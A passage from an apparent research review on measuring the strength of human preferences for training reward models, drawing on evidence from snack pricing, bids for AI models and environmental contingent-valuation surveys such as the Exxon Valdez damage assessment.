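Prices did worst in both versions, though online the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, since people took longer to set a price than to give a rating. Hascher and colleagues found that prices bunched together. The average price in the laboratory was $1.09 on a scale that went up to $4, and one person's prices varied only about a third as much as another person's ratings. When two foods have almost the same price, a small change in either one can reverse their order. This accounts for much of the difference in the laboratory, where leaving out close pairs shrank the disadvantage of prices from 6.6 percentage points to 2.5. Online, the disadvantage stayed about the same, so something else must contribute. People may partly be stating what a snack costs in a shop.

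Judging snacks is like judging responses in that the stakes are low, people judge many items quickly, and tastes differ. But people often buy snacks and know roughly what they cost, whereas a single response to somebody else's prompt has no market price. An annotator might therefore be less tempted to copy a shop price, but find it harder to think of any price. Annotators also don't get to use the response they choose, while people who choose a snack can eat it.

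More importantly, Hascher and colleagues had people price each food alone and used the prices to predict which of two foods a person would pick. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators saw both responses, chose one, and then priced the difference, so bunched prices could not reverse the choice. The snack experiments are therefore a reason not to replace comparisons with prices. They are less informative about adding a price to a comparison, because they did not test whether prices or ratings better reflect how much more one thing matters than another.

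### Bids for AI models

Two studies have asked people for both ratings and bids on AI output, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 Americans rated text from four anonymous models on qualities such as clarity and originality, then chose a model and bid up to $15 for premium access to it. The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8 percent of people bid nothing. Ratings explained less than 1 percent of the variation in bids. Each additional point of aesthetic quality on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, with a standard error of 65 cents. Karim concludes that users do not pay extra for beautiful prose, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was small.

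Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found close agreement between how people rated models and how much they would pay for them. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four models at once, rank them, rate each on a slider from 0 to 100 and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to it, up to $10. One model was a generic version of Llama, and the other three adapted it to users' preferences in different ways. The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2 percent of bids were zero. Ratings and bids put the same model on top 72.3 percent of the time. People's ratings and rankings were about as consistent, agreeing on the top model 68.8 percent of the time.

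The bids even reproduced the sizes of the differences, at least on average:

| Compared with the generic model | Rating | Weekly bid | Cents per rating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on each person's preferences | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 7.6 |
| Given a description of the user | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 6.1 |

People gave their ratings before their bids, so some may have converted their ratings into bids. Still, if one point corresponds to about 7 cents throughout, the bids add little information to the slider ratings. The ratings were also slightly better at separating the two fine-tuned models, while the bids narrowly failed to show a difference.

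The most likely reason for the conflict is that Karim compared bids from different people, while Kirk and colleagues compared bids from the same person. How much someone bids depends on their income and on whether they pay for software at all. These factors varied far more between people than quality did between models, but they cancel out when one person bids on all four models. The bids were hypothetical in both studies, so that cannot explain the difference.

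Squared-error training counts every dollar equally, so an annotator who types amounts around $20 will influence the scores far more than one who types around $1, even if their preferences are equally strong. Dividing each person's amounts by that person's average removes this imbalance, but only if everyone sees a similar mix of prompts. If one annotator handles medical questions and another handles invitations, the division would also make a dangerous dose in a medical answer count no more than a spelling mistake in an invitation.

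### Measuring strength without money

Most developers who want to know the strength of a preference use labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" instead of amounts of money. The labels are easy to collect but not very stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs that annotators had called "much better", because the "slightly better" answers changed so often when the comparisons were repeated.

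It isn't obvious how many points "much better" should be worth, and earlier methods fixed the number by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate from the data how large a difference in scores must be before annotators move from one label to the next. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer labels, including ties, make a reward model less prone to fitting noise, which is a theoretical reason to keep them.

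Neither approach can fully separate how important a difference is from how obvious it is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked the strength labels in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, against the judgments of annotators whose answers had not been used to produce those labels. Stronger labels did predict that another annotator would favor the same response, but the paper notes that this could mean either that the response is much better or that its advantage is easy to see. For example, an annotator might confidently label a response "much better" because the other one has a spelling mistake, which is minor but easy to spot.

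Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from how people answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues) uses response times and agreement between annotators, assuming that people decide faster and agree more when a preference is strong. Both signals are noisy. In one dataset, for example, the recorded time included time spent writing explanations. *ResponseRank* therefore compares signals only within groups of similar judgments, so that a fast annotator isn't mistaken for one with strong preferences. The same precaution would suit stated amounts. A developer could use only the order of each annotator's amounts, but would lose the exact ratios that made the amounts attractive.

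Lotteries could recover those ratios without money. Utility theory measures how much a person values an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that a text generator is a lottery, since it produces each possible text with some probability. An annotator could choose between correcting the spelling slip for certain and a 5 percent chance of correcting the dangerous dose. If the annotator finds the two equally good, correcting the dose is worth 1/0.05 = 20 times as much to them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as future work, along with giving annotators a fixed budget to spend, but no known study has used lotteries to collect annotators' values.

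Lotteries might still have the problem of the starting point. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people treat the fixed option in a question as something they already have. If so, an annotator might demand a higher chance of correcting the dangerous dose before giving up the certain correction, which would make the dangerous dose look less important than it is.

A simpler question, which involves neither money nor chance, is which of two mistakes the assistant should correct if it could correct only one. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators answered a similar question when they chose between models that differed on three prompts. The answer shows which mistake matters more, though not by what ratio, and unlike ordinary preference data, it provides a comparison across prompts.

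## Survey biases known from environmental valuation

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators typed sums of money that they would never have to pay. Environmental economists have relied on answers like these since the 1970s, and an oil spill led them to examine the errors in such answers closely.

### The Exxon Valdez and the panel of 1993

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Many Americans cared about the damage even though they had never visited the sound and never would. Economists call their loss passive-use value, and it can't be measured from market prices or travel records. To estimate it, the state of Alaska funded a contingent valuation survey. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) recounts that the survey estimated Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, while another study put the loss from spoiled recreation at only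 $4 million. Exxon settled, spending about $1 billion on damages and $2 billion on response and restoration. It also held a conference on research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for assessing future spills, so it asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a survey could be the starting point for a court assessing damages if interviewers questioned a random sample, preferably in person, described the program accurately, and reminded people of their budgets and of similar places that the spill had left unharmed.

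The panel wanted surveys to have people vote yes or no on a program at a stated price, as in a referendum, rather than name a sum. People rarely have to put a price on a public good, so the panel expected the sums they named to depend on trivial details of the question. People can also name a huge sum to make a point, since they won't have to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum's question asked for the most an annotator would pay, which is the kind of question the panel advised against.

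It also recommended asking for willingness to pay, even though it described willingness to accept as the correct measure for damage that had already happened. It argued that people would probably demand unrealistically large compensation, whereas willingness to pay was "the conservative choice". A conservative estimate makes sense in a lawsuit because it protects the defendant from paying too much. Preference data offer no equivalent choice, because understating the value of response A overstates the relative value of response B.

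Only some of the biases that economists have found in environmental valuation surveys depend on money. Anchoring occurs when the form includes a number, and hypothetical bias occurs when respondents don't bear the cost they are asked about. Insensitivity to scope, yes-saying and protest can affect a plain choice between two responses.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the purchase is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that measured both for the same product or service. The stated amounts were 21 percent too high on average, though 16 of the 115 comparisons went the other way. The size of the bias depended on the product, the participants and the method:

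| Predicted overstatement | Direct question | Choices among products |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods | 9% | 19% |
| Specialty goods, which take a lot of searching | 28% | 40% |
| Convenience goods, students only | −2% | 7% |

The right-hand column shows results from a method in which people chose among products that differed in price and other features, and researchers used the choices to estimate what each feature was worth. Many marketing researchers had expected this method to be more accurate because it resembles shopping, but it did poorly. The error lies in how much weight people give to a price they won't have to pay. Chatbot responses have no price, so this result is not an argument against asking people to compare two of them.

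Hypothetical bias may be larger for public goods. Carson cites a meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers in which more people offered to contribute when the contribution was hypothetical, but they offered about the same amounts as people who actually gave.

Like the gap between buying and selling prices, the bias would distort a reward model only if it were larger for some topics than for others. If one topic behaved like specialty goods and another like convenience goods, their relative weight would shift by a factor of 1.28/1.09, or 1.17. Asking about one topic as a loss and the other as a gain could shift it by a much larger factor, 3.28.

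Something similar could happen in a plain choice between responses when one would take the user more effort to follow. Suppose a user asks how to free up space on a laptop. One response recommends a full backup and a check of every folder, and the other names two folders that are safe to empty. An annotator can favor the thorough response without having to do the work, much as a survey respondent can support protecting a river without paying for it. This is an inference from the surveys, which measured only payments.

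### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant number on a later judgment. In a typical experiment, people look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for an item, and then state the most they would pay. Those with higher digits tend to name higher prices.

*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated price (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). The anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in prices, less than early experiments had suggested. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Anchors that seemed relevant, such as a price someone else had paid, had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.21 for openly random ones.

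Li and colleagues also conclude that anchors affect buying prices more than selling prices, but the evidence for this is weak. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27 for buying and 0.25 for selling. After controlling for other features of the studies, the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only in two of the five main models. Anchoring therefore gives little reason to prefer one kind of price over the other.

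A sample answer in an annotation form's instructions, or the starting position of a slider, can act as an anchor. Suppose annotators would pay $5 to correct a dangerous dose and 5 cents to correct a spelling mistake, but the instructions mention $2 as an example. If every answer moves a fifth of the way toward $2, the amounts become $4.40 and $0.44, and the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10. A form that asks only which response is better avoids this distortion because it contains no number to anchor on.

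### Insensitivity to scope

People should usually be willing to pay more for more of something they value. A scope test checks whether they are. In the best-known failure, William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to a shopping mall what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the program would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answer was as high for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

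Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, describe the embedding effect, in which people give similar values to things that theory says they should value differently. In one example, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Critics suspect that respondents are paying for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't grow with the number of lakes.

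Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, offer another explanation for the bird result. The questionnaire also described the birds saved as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and they argue that the three programs look much alike when described this way. Michael Hanemann later repeated the survey in a shopping mall with programs that affected 1% and 10% of the birds, and found a sizable difference in what people would pay.

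Carson and colleagues counted 31 studies in which separate groups gave higher values to the larger good and four in which they did not. Some failures came from weak statistics. One analysis of wilderness areas found no sign that people valued larger areas more (p = 0.42), but a simple regression on the same data showed that they did (p = 0.01). A study passes if it detects any increase, which is not a very demanding standard. In two of the best surveys, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger program. Whether that increase is large enough depends on how quickly further protection loses its value to them.

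People pass scope tests far more easily when each person values both sizes of the good, perhaps because they notice the difference and want to be consistent. Side-by-side comparison should therefore prevent the most obvious failure in annotation. A reader who sees a response with one factual error next to a response with five can tell which is worse, if they recognize the errors.

The risk arises when the two flawed responses appear in different pairs. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters prefer a flawless response to one with a single error 80 times in 100, and to one with five errors 82 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalties are 1.39 and 1.52. The four extra errors increase the penalty by less than a tenth, so a reward model trained on these pairs would give the two flawed responses almost the same score.

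That may sometimes be right. A lawyer might find a contract with one wrong clause as unusable as one with five, just as an ecologist might see little difference between losing 0.02 percent and 2 percent of a bird population.

It is unclear whether annotators neglect the number of errors when they shouldn't. None of the annotation studies cited so far reports a test that varied only the number of errors, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence is the Arena analysis by Fradkin and colleagues, but its accuracy scores did not count errors.

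Small risks cause more predictable problems. When Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham described risk reductions only in words, the size of the reduction had almost no effect on what people would pay. When they added one of their visual aids, the amounts rose nearly in proportion to the reduction. An annotator might have the same difficulty comparing advice that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm with advice that has a 1 in 10,000 chance, especially if the responses don't state the odds.

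### Yes-saying and protest answers

The yes-or-no vote that the panel recommended is prone to yes-saying, in which people say yes whatever the price because they want to please the interviewer or because saving birds sounds like the right answer. Carson and colleagues describe a test with the Exxon Valdez questionnaire in which half the respondents answered aloud and half put a written answer into a locked ballot box. The two groups' willingness to pay did not differ significantly. A secret ballot removes the pressure to please an interviewer, but people can still say yes in order to think well of themselves.

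*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 sets of yes-or-no answers. In 22 percent of the comparisons between two prices, a larger share of people said yes to the higher price. Near the top of the price range, an average of 23 percent still said yes.

These figures are consistent with yes-saying, but they don't measure it. Some people may really value the good that highly. The reversals may also be due to chance, because on average only 71 people saw each price. If 35 percent of the public would accept one price and 30 percent the next, samples of that size would show the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

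Yes-saying can affect annotation only when the question gives annotators something to agree with, such as "Should A replace B?" An annotator who tends to agree will favor A, while one reluctant to give up the current response will favor B. These effects could cancel out, so an even split would not show that the form is neutral. A choice between two unmarked responses avoids yes-saying, but annotators could still try to please the developer if the form reveals which response comes from the new model.

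People give protest answers when they reject the question instead of answering it. Someone who cares about the Alaskan coast may vote against paying to protect it because they think the oil company should pay or doubt the program would work. Many of the zeros in Sunstein's Facebook survey may also be protest answers.

The number of zeros is a poor measure of protest because a zero could also mean, as in the bids for AI models, that the person had no use for the item. Researchers also cannot safely delete every answer that looks like a protest. Arrow and colleagues warn that removing such answers, together with unrealistically high ones, can leave a sample made up mostly of unusually interested people.

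Protest can occur even in a simple comparison, when an annotator objects to both responses. Suppose a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages, and both responses give instructions. An annotator who thinks the assistant should have refused can't say so if the form requires a winner. Picking at random would only add noise to the data. But if the annotator picks the vaguer response because it does less harm, this would train the reward model to score vague instructions higher, and it might then do the same for harmless requests.

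### The dispute over the whole method

Some economists reject contingent valuation. *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (Hausman, 2012) lists three problems that two decades of research had failed to solve, namely hypothetical bias, the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and the embedding effect. Hausman believes that respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". If so, a better questionnaire cannot help, because there is no stable value to measure. Hausman would rather have no number than one from contingent valuation, and would leave the decision to Congress or to experts who work out the cost of restoring the habitat.

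Carson replies that good surveys usually pass scope tests and that the gap between buying and selling prices also appears in real transactions. Much of the evidence for hypothetical bias comes from experiments in which people knew their answers would change nothing. Carson argues that people have a reason to answer a yes-or-no question truthfully when they believe the survey may influence a policy they would have to pay for.

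Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment after the Exxon Valdez spill, and Hausman edited the book of research from Exxon's conference.

They also disagree about what would settle the matter. Hausman would reconsider if surveys routinely passed an adding-up test, which uses three groups. One group values protecting one bay, another values protecting a second bay after learning that the first is already safe, and a third values protecting both. The first two values should add up to the third. If people would pay $30 for each bay but only $35 for both, the survey fails. It would still pass a scope test, which is less strict and only requires people to value protecting both bays more than protecting one.

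Carson objects that the second group has to imagine having received and paid for something it never got. Students also failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they often bought, so failing the test does not distinguish surveys from ordinary purchases. This is a reasonable defense of surveys as a guide to what people would buy, but it does not show that preferences are stable, since preferences for pizza may be unstable too.

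Carson's preferred evidence is that survey values agree with behavior. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behavior, such as spending on travel or housing. Carson acknowledges that journals seem to have favored ratios close to one or very large. The comparisons also cover only goods that people use, such as fishing sites, so they cannot show whether surveys correctly measure passive-use value, which was the main point in dispute after the Exxon Valdez spill.

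Later work has not ended the argument. According to Whitehead's *A Comment on “Reply to ‘On the adequacy of scope test results’”*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train found in 2015 that their survey data failed an adding-up test. Whitehead disputed their analysis, and they found a mistake in the criticism. Whitehead (2024) accepts the correction but maintains that it does not change the conclusions.

The 2025 analysis by Whitehead and colleagues shows another weakness in how researchers turn votes into values. Six statistical methods gave similar values, between $18 and $21, with tidy textbook data. With the 120 real data sets, which were in a mixture of currencies, the average value was 332 by the most cautious method and more than 1,000 by some others. The cautious method is designed to give a lower bound, so some difference is expected, but a threefold difference leaves a lot of room for dispute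 in court.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies Hausman's criticism to annotation. Comparisons are less vulnerable to it than dollar amounts, however. Arrow and colleagues note that market researchers estimate relative demand more successfully than absolute demand. They suggest asking people how much they would pay to prevent one spill compared with a standard one, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Annotators use a similar scale to say how much better one response is than another.

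Comparisons can still fail a version of Hausman's test, because differences between Bradley–Terry scores must also add up. In the earlier example, the flawless response led the response with one error by 1.39. Suppose the response with one error then beats the response with five errors 75 times in 100, a lead of 1.10. The flawless response should therefore lead the response with five errors by 2.49 and win about 92 times in 100, but it won only 82. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the penalty for the extra errors would depend on which pairs the developer collected.

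## Changes to the question and the procedure that have been tested

Hausman thinks no questionnaire can make stated values reliable, while Carson thinks a good one usually can. Economists have tested several ways to improve the question or the procedure, and they often judge a change by whether the WTA/WTP gap shrinks. This test doesn't require knowing the true value of the good, but it is imperfect because the two prices can agree and both be wrong, and a good that is hard to replace may really have two different prices.

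### A payment rule that rewards honesty

People who expect to haggle have a reason to misstate what a thing is worth to them. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason. For a buyer, it has three steps:

1. The buyer states the most they would pay for a mug.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, for instance between $0 and $10.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer gets the mug and pays the drawn price. Otherwise, the buyer keeps the money.

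The stated amount determines whether the buyer gets the mug but not what they pay for it. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to a buyer who states $4. If the drawn price is $3, the buyer pays $3, the same as if they had stated $6. If the drawn price is $5, they go without the mug and miss a $1 gain. A buyer who states $8 could lose money, since at a drawn price of $7 they would pay $7 for a mug worth $6 to them. A seller states the least they would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

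The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. Let v be the value of the mug and s the stated amount, and suppose that every price from $0 to M is equally likely. The chance that the drawn price falls between s and v is |v − s|/M, and the average loss when it does is |v − s|/2, so the expected loss is:

(v − s)² / 2M

With M at $10, an error of $2 costs 20 cents on average, and an error of 50 cents costs about one cent. Raising M to $20 halves both penalties.

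Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, report that the range of prices affects people's answers, although in theory it should not. They fixed what the good was worth to each seller, as in the token markets at Cornell, and found that sellers asked for more on average when the top of the range was raised. The smaller penalty for misstating the good's value might explain this, and so might anchoring on the highest possible price.

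The procedure also fails when people misunderstand it. A buyer who thinks they will pay whatever price they state will state less than the mug is worth to them, and a seller who thinks they will receive whatever price they state will ask for more. This would create a gap without any endowment effect. A random price does not remove the gap by itself, since the experiment at Simon Fraser University used one and a large gap remained.

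The procedure is hard to use with annotators because they have to read both responses to compare them, and then have little reason to pay for the better one. A developer could more easily sell access to a model, for example by having people bid for a subscription and then drawing a price. For a plain comparison, the closest equivalent is to give people what they choose, perhaps by continuing the conversation from the response they prefer. It is unclear how much that would help. In the snack experiments of Hascher and colleagues, ratings that could determine which food people received predicted their choices no better than ratings with nothing at stake.

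### Training and practice

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, examined whether misunderstandings could account for the gap. Earlier experimenters had taken different precautions against confusion, such as practice rounds, anonymity or a payment rule, and Plott and Zeiler combined them. They trained people in a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure and had them practice on 14 lotteries for real money. Four of the lotteries paid a small sum for certain, so anyone who valued one at a different amount had probably misunderstood the procedure. When the same people then priced mugs, there was no gap.

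A later study, *Does anonymity affect the willingness to accept and willingness to pay gap?*, tested which precaution mattered. Conventional procedures produced a gap with or without anonymity, and Plott and Zeiler's procedures produced none in either case. Familiarity with the payment rule, rather than anonymity, therefore seems to have removed the gap.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs, but found a persistent one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler had also seen a lottery gap in their practice rounds, but they left those data out of the analysis in their 2005 article, explaining in a footnote that the data were unreliable.

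In their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) concede that their abstract could mislead if read in isolation. They say they set out to explain the gap only for goods such as mugs, and that the lottery rounds were themselves the training, so nobody had practiced beforehand. They also see signs of confusion in both sets of lottery data, including many irrational valuations. In the published version (Plott and Zeiler, 2011), they add that people's beliefs about how a lottery would turn out depended on whether they stated a buying or a selling price.

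A result about mugs need not apply to lotteries. Blaming the lottery gap on confusion is less convincing, because Plott and Zeiler acknowledge that they have no general theory of what counts as a misconception. Without one, they can attribute any gap that remains after training to a misconception the training missed. Isoni and colleagues had also tried to remove the problems described in the 2005 article, but the gap remained.

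Isoni and colleagues suggest another possible reason why the mug gap disappeared. People who have just won money in practice rounds may spend it more freely, which would raise buying prices. Plott and Zeiler respond that the available data cannot test this properly. The original result is also not secure, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to replicate it in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* and failed.

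Annotators choosing between two responses have no payment rule to misunderstand, but they may be unsure whether "better" includes accuracy, or whether to judge for themselves or for the user. Practice items with explained answers could clear this up, but they take some paid time and may teach annotators to repeat the developer's taste. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) lists three possible reasons why annotators' work changes during a project: greater competence, random noise and a changing worldview. Only greater competence would make their later answers more trustworthy.

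### Experience with trading

John List tested for the endowment effect at sports-card shows by giving people one of two collectibles and letting them swap it for the other. Inexperienced collectors usually kept what they had, but dealers and experienced collectors swapped about as often as they would if ownership made no difference.

Experience may have weakened the endowment effect, but people who feel little attachment to their things may be more likely to become dealers. Dealers also see a card as stock to sell, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had already noted that the effect might not apply to goods held for resale.

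Kling, List and Zhao, in *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, propose that part of the gap comes from having to commit. Someone who must trade now while unsure what a good is worth gives up the chance to learn more first. To compensate, a buyer offers less and a seller asks for more. In their experiments, this lost chance to learn and a simple bias together helped explain the gap, and market experience weakened the bias.

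Repeated trading can also narrow the gap without improving anyone's judgment. In *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden consider the possibility that people's answers drift toward the prices they have seen. Buying and selling prices would then converge on the market price, whatever the good was worth to each person.

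The same thing could happen in annotation. If a developer shows annotators the majority's choice after every pair, or pays them for agreeing as Whitfill and Slocum did, agreement will probably rise even if nobody reads more carefully. Experience might still reduce any attachment to a particular response, because an annotator who reads hundreds of responses and keeps none of them is a little like a card dealer, though that comparison is a guess.

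### Believing that the answer counts

Consequentiality means that people believe their answers could influence whether a proposal goes ahead, and that they will have to pay if it does. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) consider consequentiality necessary, but not sufficient, for a survey to give people a reason to answer truthfully.

In *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020) examined how this belief relates to the gap. The Quebec government had commissioned a survey on the value of wetlands in northern Quebec, where dams and mines could harm water quality. In early 2014, 1,048 residents watched a video about the wetlands online and then voted on one proposal.

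In the buying version, the government would raise the protected share of the region from 14 percent to either 35 or 50 percent, and people would pay $10 to $1,000 more in tax each year. In the selling version, the government would skip the extra protection and give households a yearly tax credit of $100 to $1,500. The researchers assigned the version, the level of protection and the amount at random. After voting, people said how likely they thought the government was to take the votes into account.

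Only 23 percent thought this somewhat or very likely. In this group, the average selling price was between $951 and $1,033 a year, depending on the statistical model, and the average buying price was between $836 and $960. The ratio of selling price to buying price ranged from 1.01 to 1.18, compared with Tuncel and Hammitt's average of 6.23 for environmental goods.

For everyone else, the survey failed to measure a selling price. In the model that ignores beliefs, the published coefficients imply that the share of people who accept the tax credit rises only from 24.0 percent at $100 to 24.5 percent at $1,500. The average selling price in this model is the amount that half of people would accept, and extending such a flat line to 50 percent gives $55,743, with a standard error more than ten times as large. Among those who thought the vote would count, the share rises from 26 to 63 percent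 over the same range, so the 50 percent point falls within the range of amounts that people saw.

The result therefore doesn't show that believing in the vote closed a large gap, because nobody knows how large the gap was among the doubters. The believers' ratio of 1.18 is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.46, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1, which rules out a ratio of 6 but not one of 2.

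The researchers also didn't assign beliefs at random, so people who expect the government to listen may differ in other ways from those who don't. To allow for this, Vossler and colleagues used the date each person answered, since an election was approaching and the political mood was changing. They found no sign of a problem, but the standard error of the ratio rose to 1.62, so this check could easily have missed one.

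The survey results also did not show that respondents valued protecting 50 percent of the region more than protecting 35 percent. This may be reasonable, because they had been told in the survey that ecologists considered 35 percent enough to maintain water quality.

Telling annotators that their choices will train a model takes almost no effort, but it could change what they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lauren Treiman and colleagues on people who believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system the norms they wanted it to follow. That may be useful if the developer wants to know how an assistant should answer everyone, but it distorts the data if the developer wants to know which answer an individual would like to receive.

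### Single yes-or-no questions

Each person in the Quebec survey voted once, on a single amount. Drawing on work by Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, Vossler and colleagues give four conditions under which people have no reason to lie in a vote like this. People must care about the outcome, the authority must be able to make them pay, the vote must be a yes or no on a single project, and more yes votes must never make the project less likely.

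People can answer more strategically when they name a sum than when they answer a single yes-or-no question. Someone who thinks their answer will affect the price has a reason to name a low sum as a buyer and a high one as a seller, which widens the gap between the two. Vossler and colleagues reviewed 45 earlier surveys that compared buying and selling prices, and 91 percent of them relied entirely on formats other than a single yes-or-no question. Strategic answers may therefore have inflated many published gaps.

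The drawback of yes-or-no questions, as in the chatbot surveys, is that each answer contains very little information. In 18 percent of the 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues examined, a standard formula gave a negative average willingness to pay. The formula uses the same logit curve as the chatbot surveys, except that the price A replaces its logarithm:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βA)))

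The method then takes the price at which half say yes, −α/β, as the average willingness to pay. Suppose the fitted curve starts at 40 percent for a price of zero, so that α = ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, and β is −0.01. The average is then −$41. This implies that the typical person would need $41 in compensation for the project, even though 40 percent would support it if it were free and the rest may just not care. Other methods rule out negative values, but they need extra assumptions about answers the survey didn't collect.

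A pairwise comparison is already a single choice between two options, and it avoids these problems because it involves no price. A developer who wants dollar amounts could ask "Would you pay $1 for the better response?" and vary the sum at random. This would stop annotators from naming extreme sums, but the developer would need many more answers and would have to watch for annotators who tend to say yes whatever the sum.

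Vossler and colleagues warn that the first valuation question creates a reference point for the next, which is another reason to ask each person only one. A developer can't avoid this effect when annotators judge hundreds of pairs in a row, but showing the pairs in random order at least prevents one pair from always influencing the same next pair.

### Warnings and questions about certainty

Some researchers warn survey participants about hypothetical bias before asking for a price. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor tested the best-known warning in 1999. They told participants that people often say yes more readily when no money is at stake, and asked them to vote as if they really had to pay. With this warning, hypothetical votes came close to real ones. Later results were less consistent. In List's sports-card auctions, a warning worked for ordinary collectors but not for dealers.

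People given such a script also learn which way their answers are likely to be wrong. The script may lower every answer, including those that would have been accurate without it. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the answers with real payments.

A certainty follow-up asks people who said yes how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and researchers then count an unsure yes as a no. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay $20, and of those 60, 50 give a certainty of at least 7 and 35 give at least 9. If 36 people pay when the offer becomes real, 9 looks like the right cutoff. Another good may need a different cutoff, and without real payments to compare against, the researcher could defend any figure from 35 to 60.

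Both methods would be easy to add to an annotation form, though the case for adding them is an inference from surveys about money. A warning might read, "People often favor long instructions that they would not follow. Choose the response you would use." This could help in cases like the advice on freeing up laptop space, but it could also lead annotators to penalize thoroughness when a user needs it.

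Annotators can easily say how sure they are of a choice. Survey researchers get a cautious estimate by counting an unsure yes in a vote on spending as a no, but a developer can't do the same with comparisons because neither response is the cautious choice. An annotator's certainty, like the label "much better", may also reflect how obvious a flaw is rather than how much it matters.

### Features of studies with smaller gaps

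In Tuncel and Hammitt's meta-analysis, WTA/WTP ratios were lower in studies whose methods gave people a reason to answer honestly, and in more recent studies.

These are correlations across studies, so they don't show that adopting any one feature would shrink the gap. Researchers can sell mugs for real money much more easily than wetlands, and mugs tend to have smaller gaps anyway. As Vossler and colleagues point out, the meta-analysis pooled all types of goods, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds within a particular type. The year of publication might be a proxy for better methods in general.

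Weaknesses also tend to occur together. In 73 percent of the 45 surveys that Vossler and colleagues reviewed, people could avoid paying in every version, for instance because payment was voluntary. In 62 percent, the only comparison was between two prices given by the same people. A survey with several such weaknesses cannot show which of them widened its gap.

### Changing how people choose in a reward-learning task

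In the closest test from reward learning, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined whether they could make people's choices fit the formula that a training method assumes. They did not measure a gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Participants compared short drives by a vehicle on a grid, usually three moves long. In the main game, a move normally lost one or two points, a coin earned one, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50.

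People can judge a drive by the points scored so far, as most reward-learning methods assume they do. They can also judge it by regret, the difference between the best final score possible at the start and the best still possible after the drive. Knox and colleagues had found that regret matched people's choices better than points did.

Suppose the destination is six moves away and each move costs one point. Drive X goes three moves in the wrong direction and ends on a coin, for a score of −2. Drive Y goes three moves toward the destination, for a score of −3. X has the higher score, but it is now nine moves from the destination and can finish with at most 39 points. Y can still finish with 44, so regret is 5 for X and 0 for Y.

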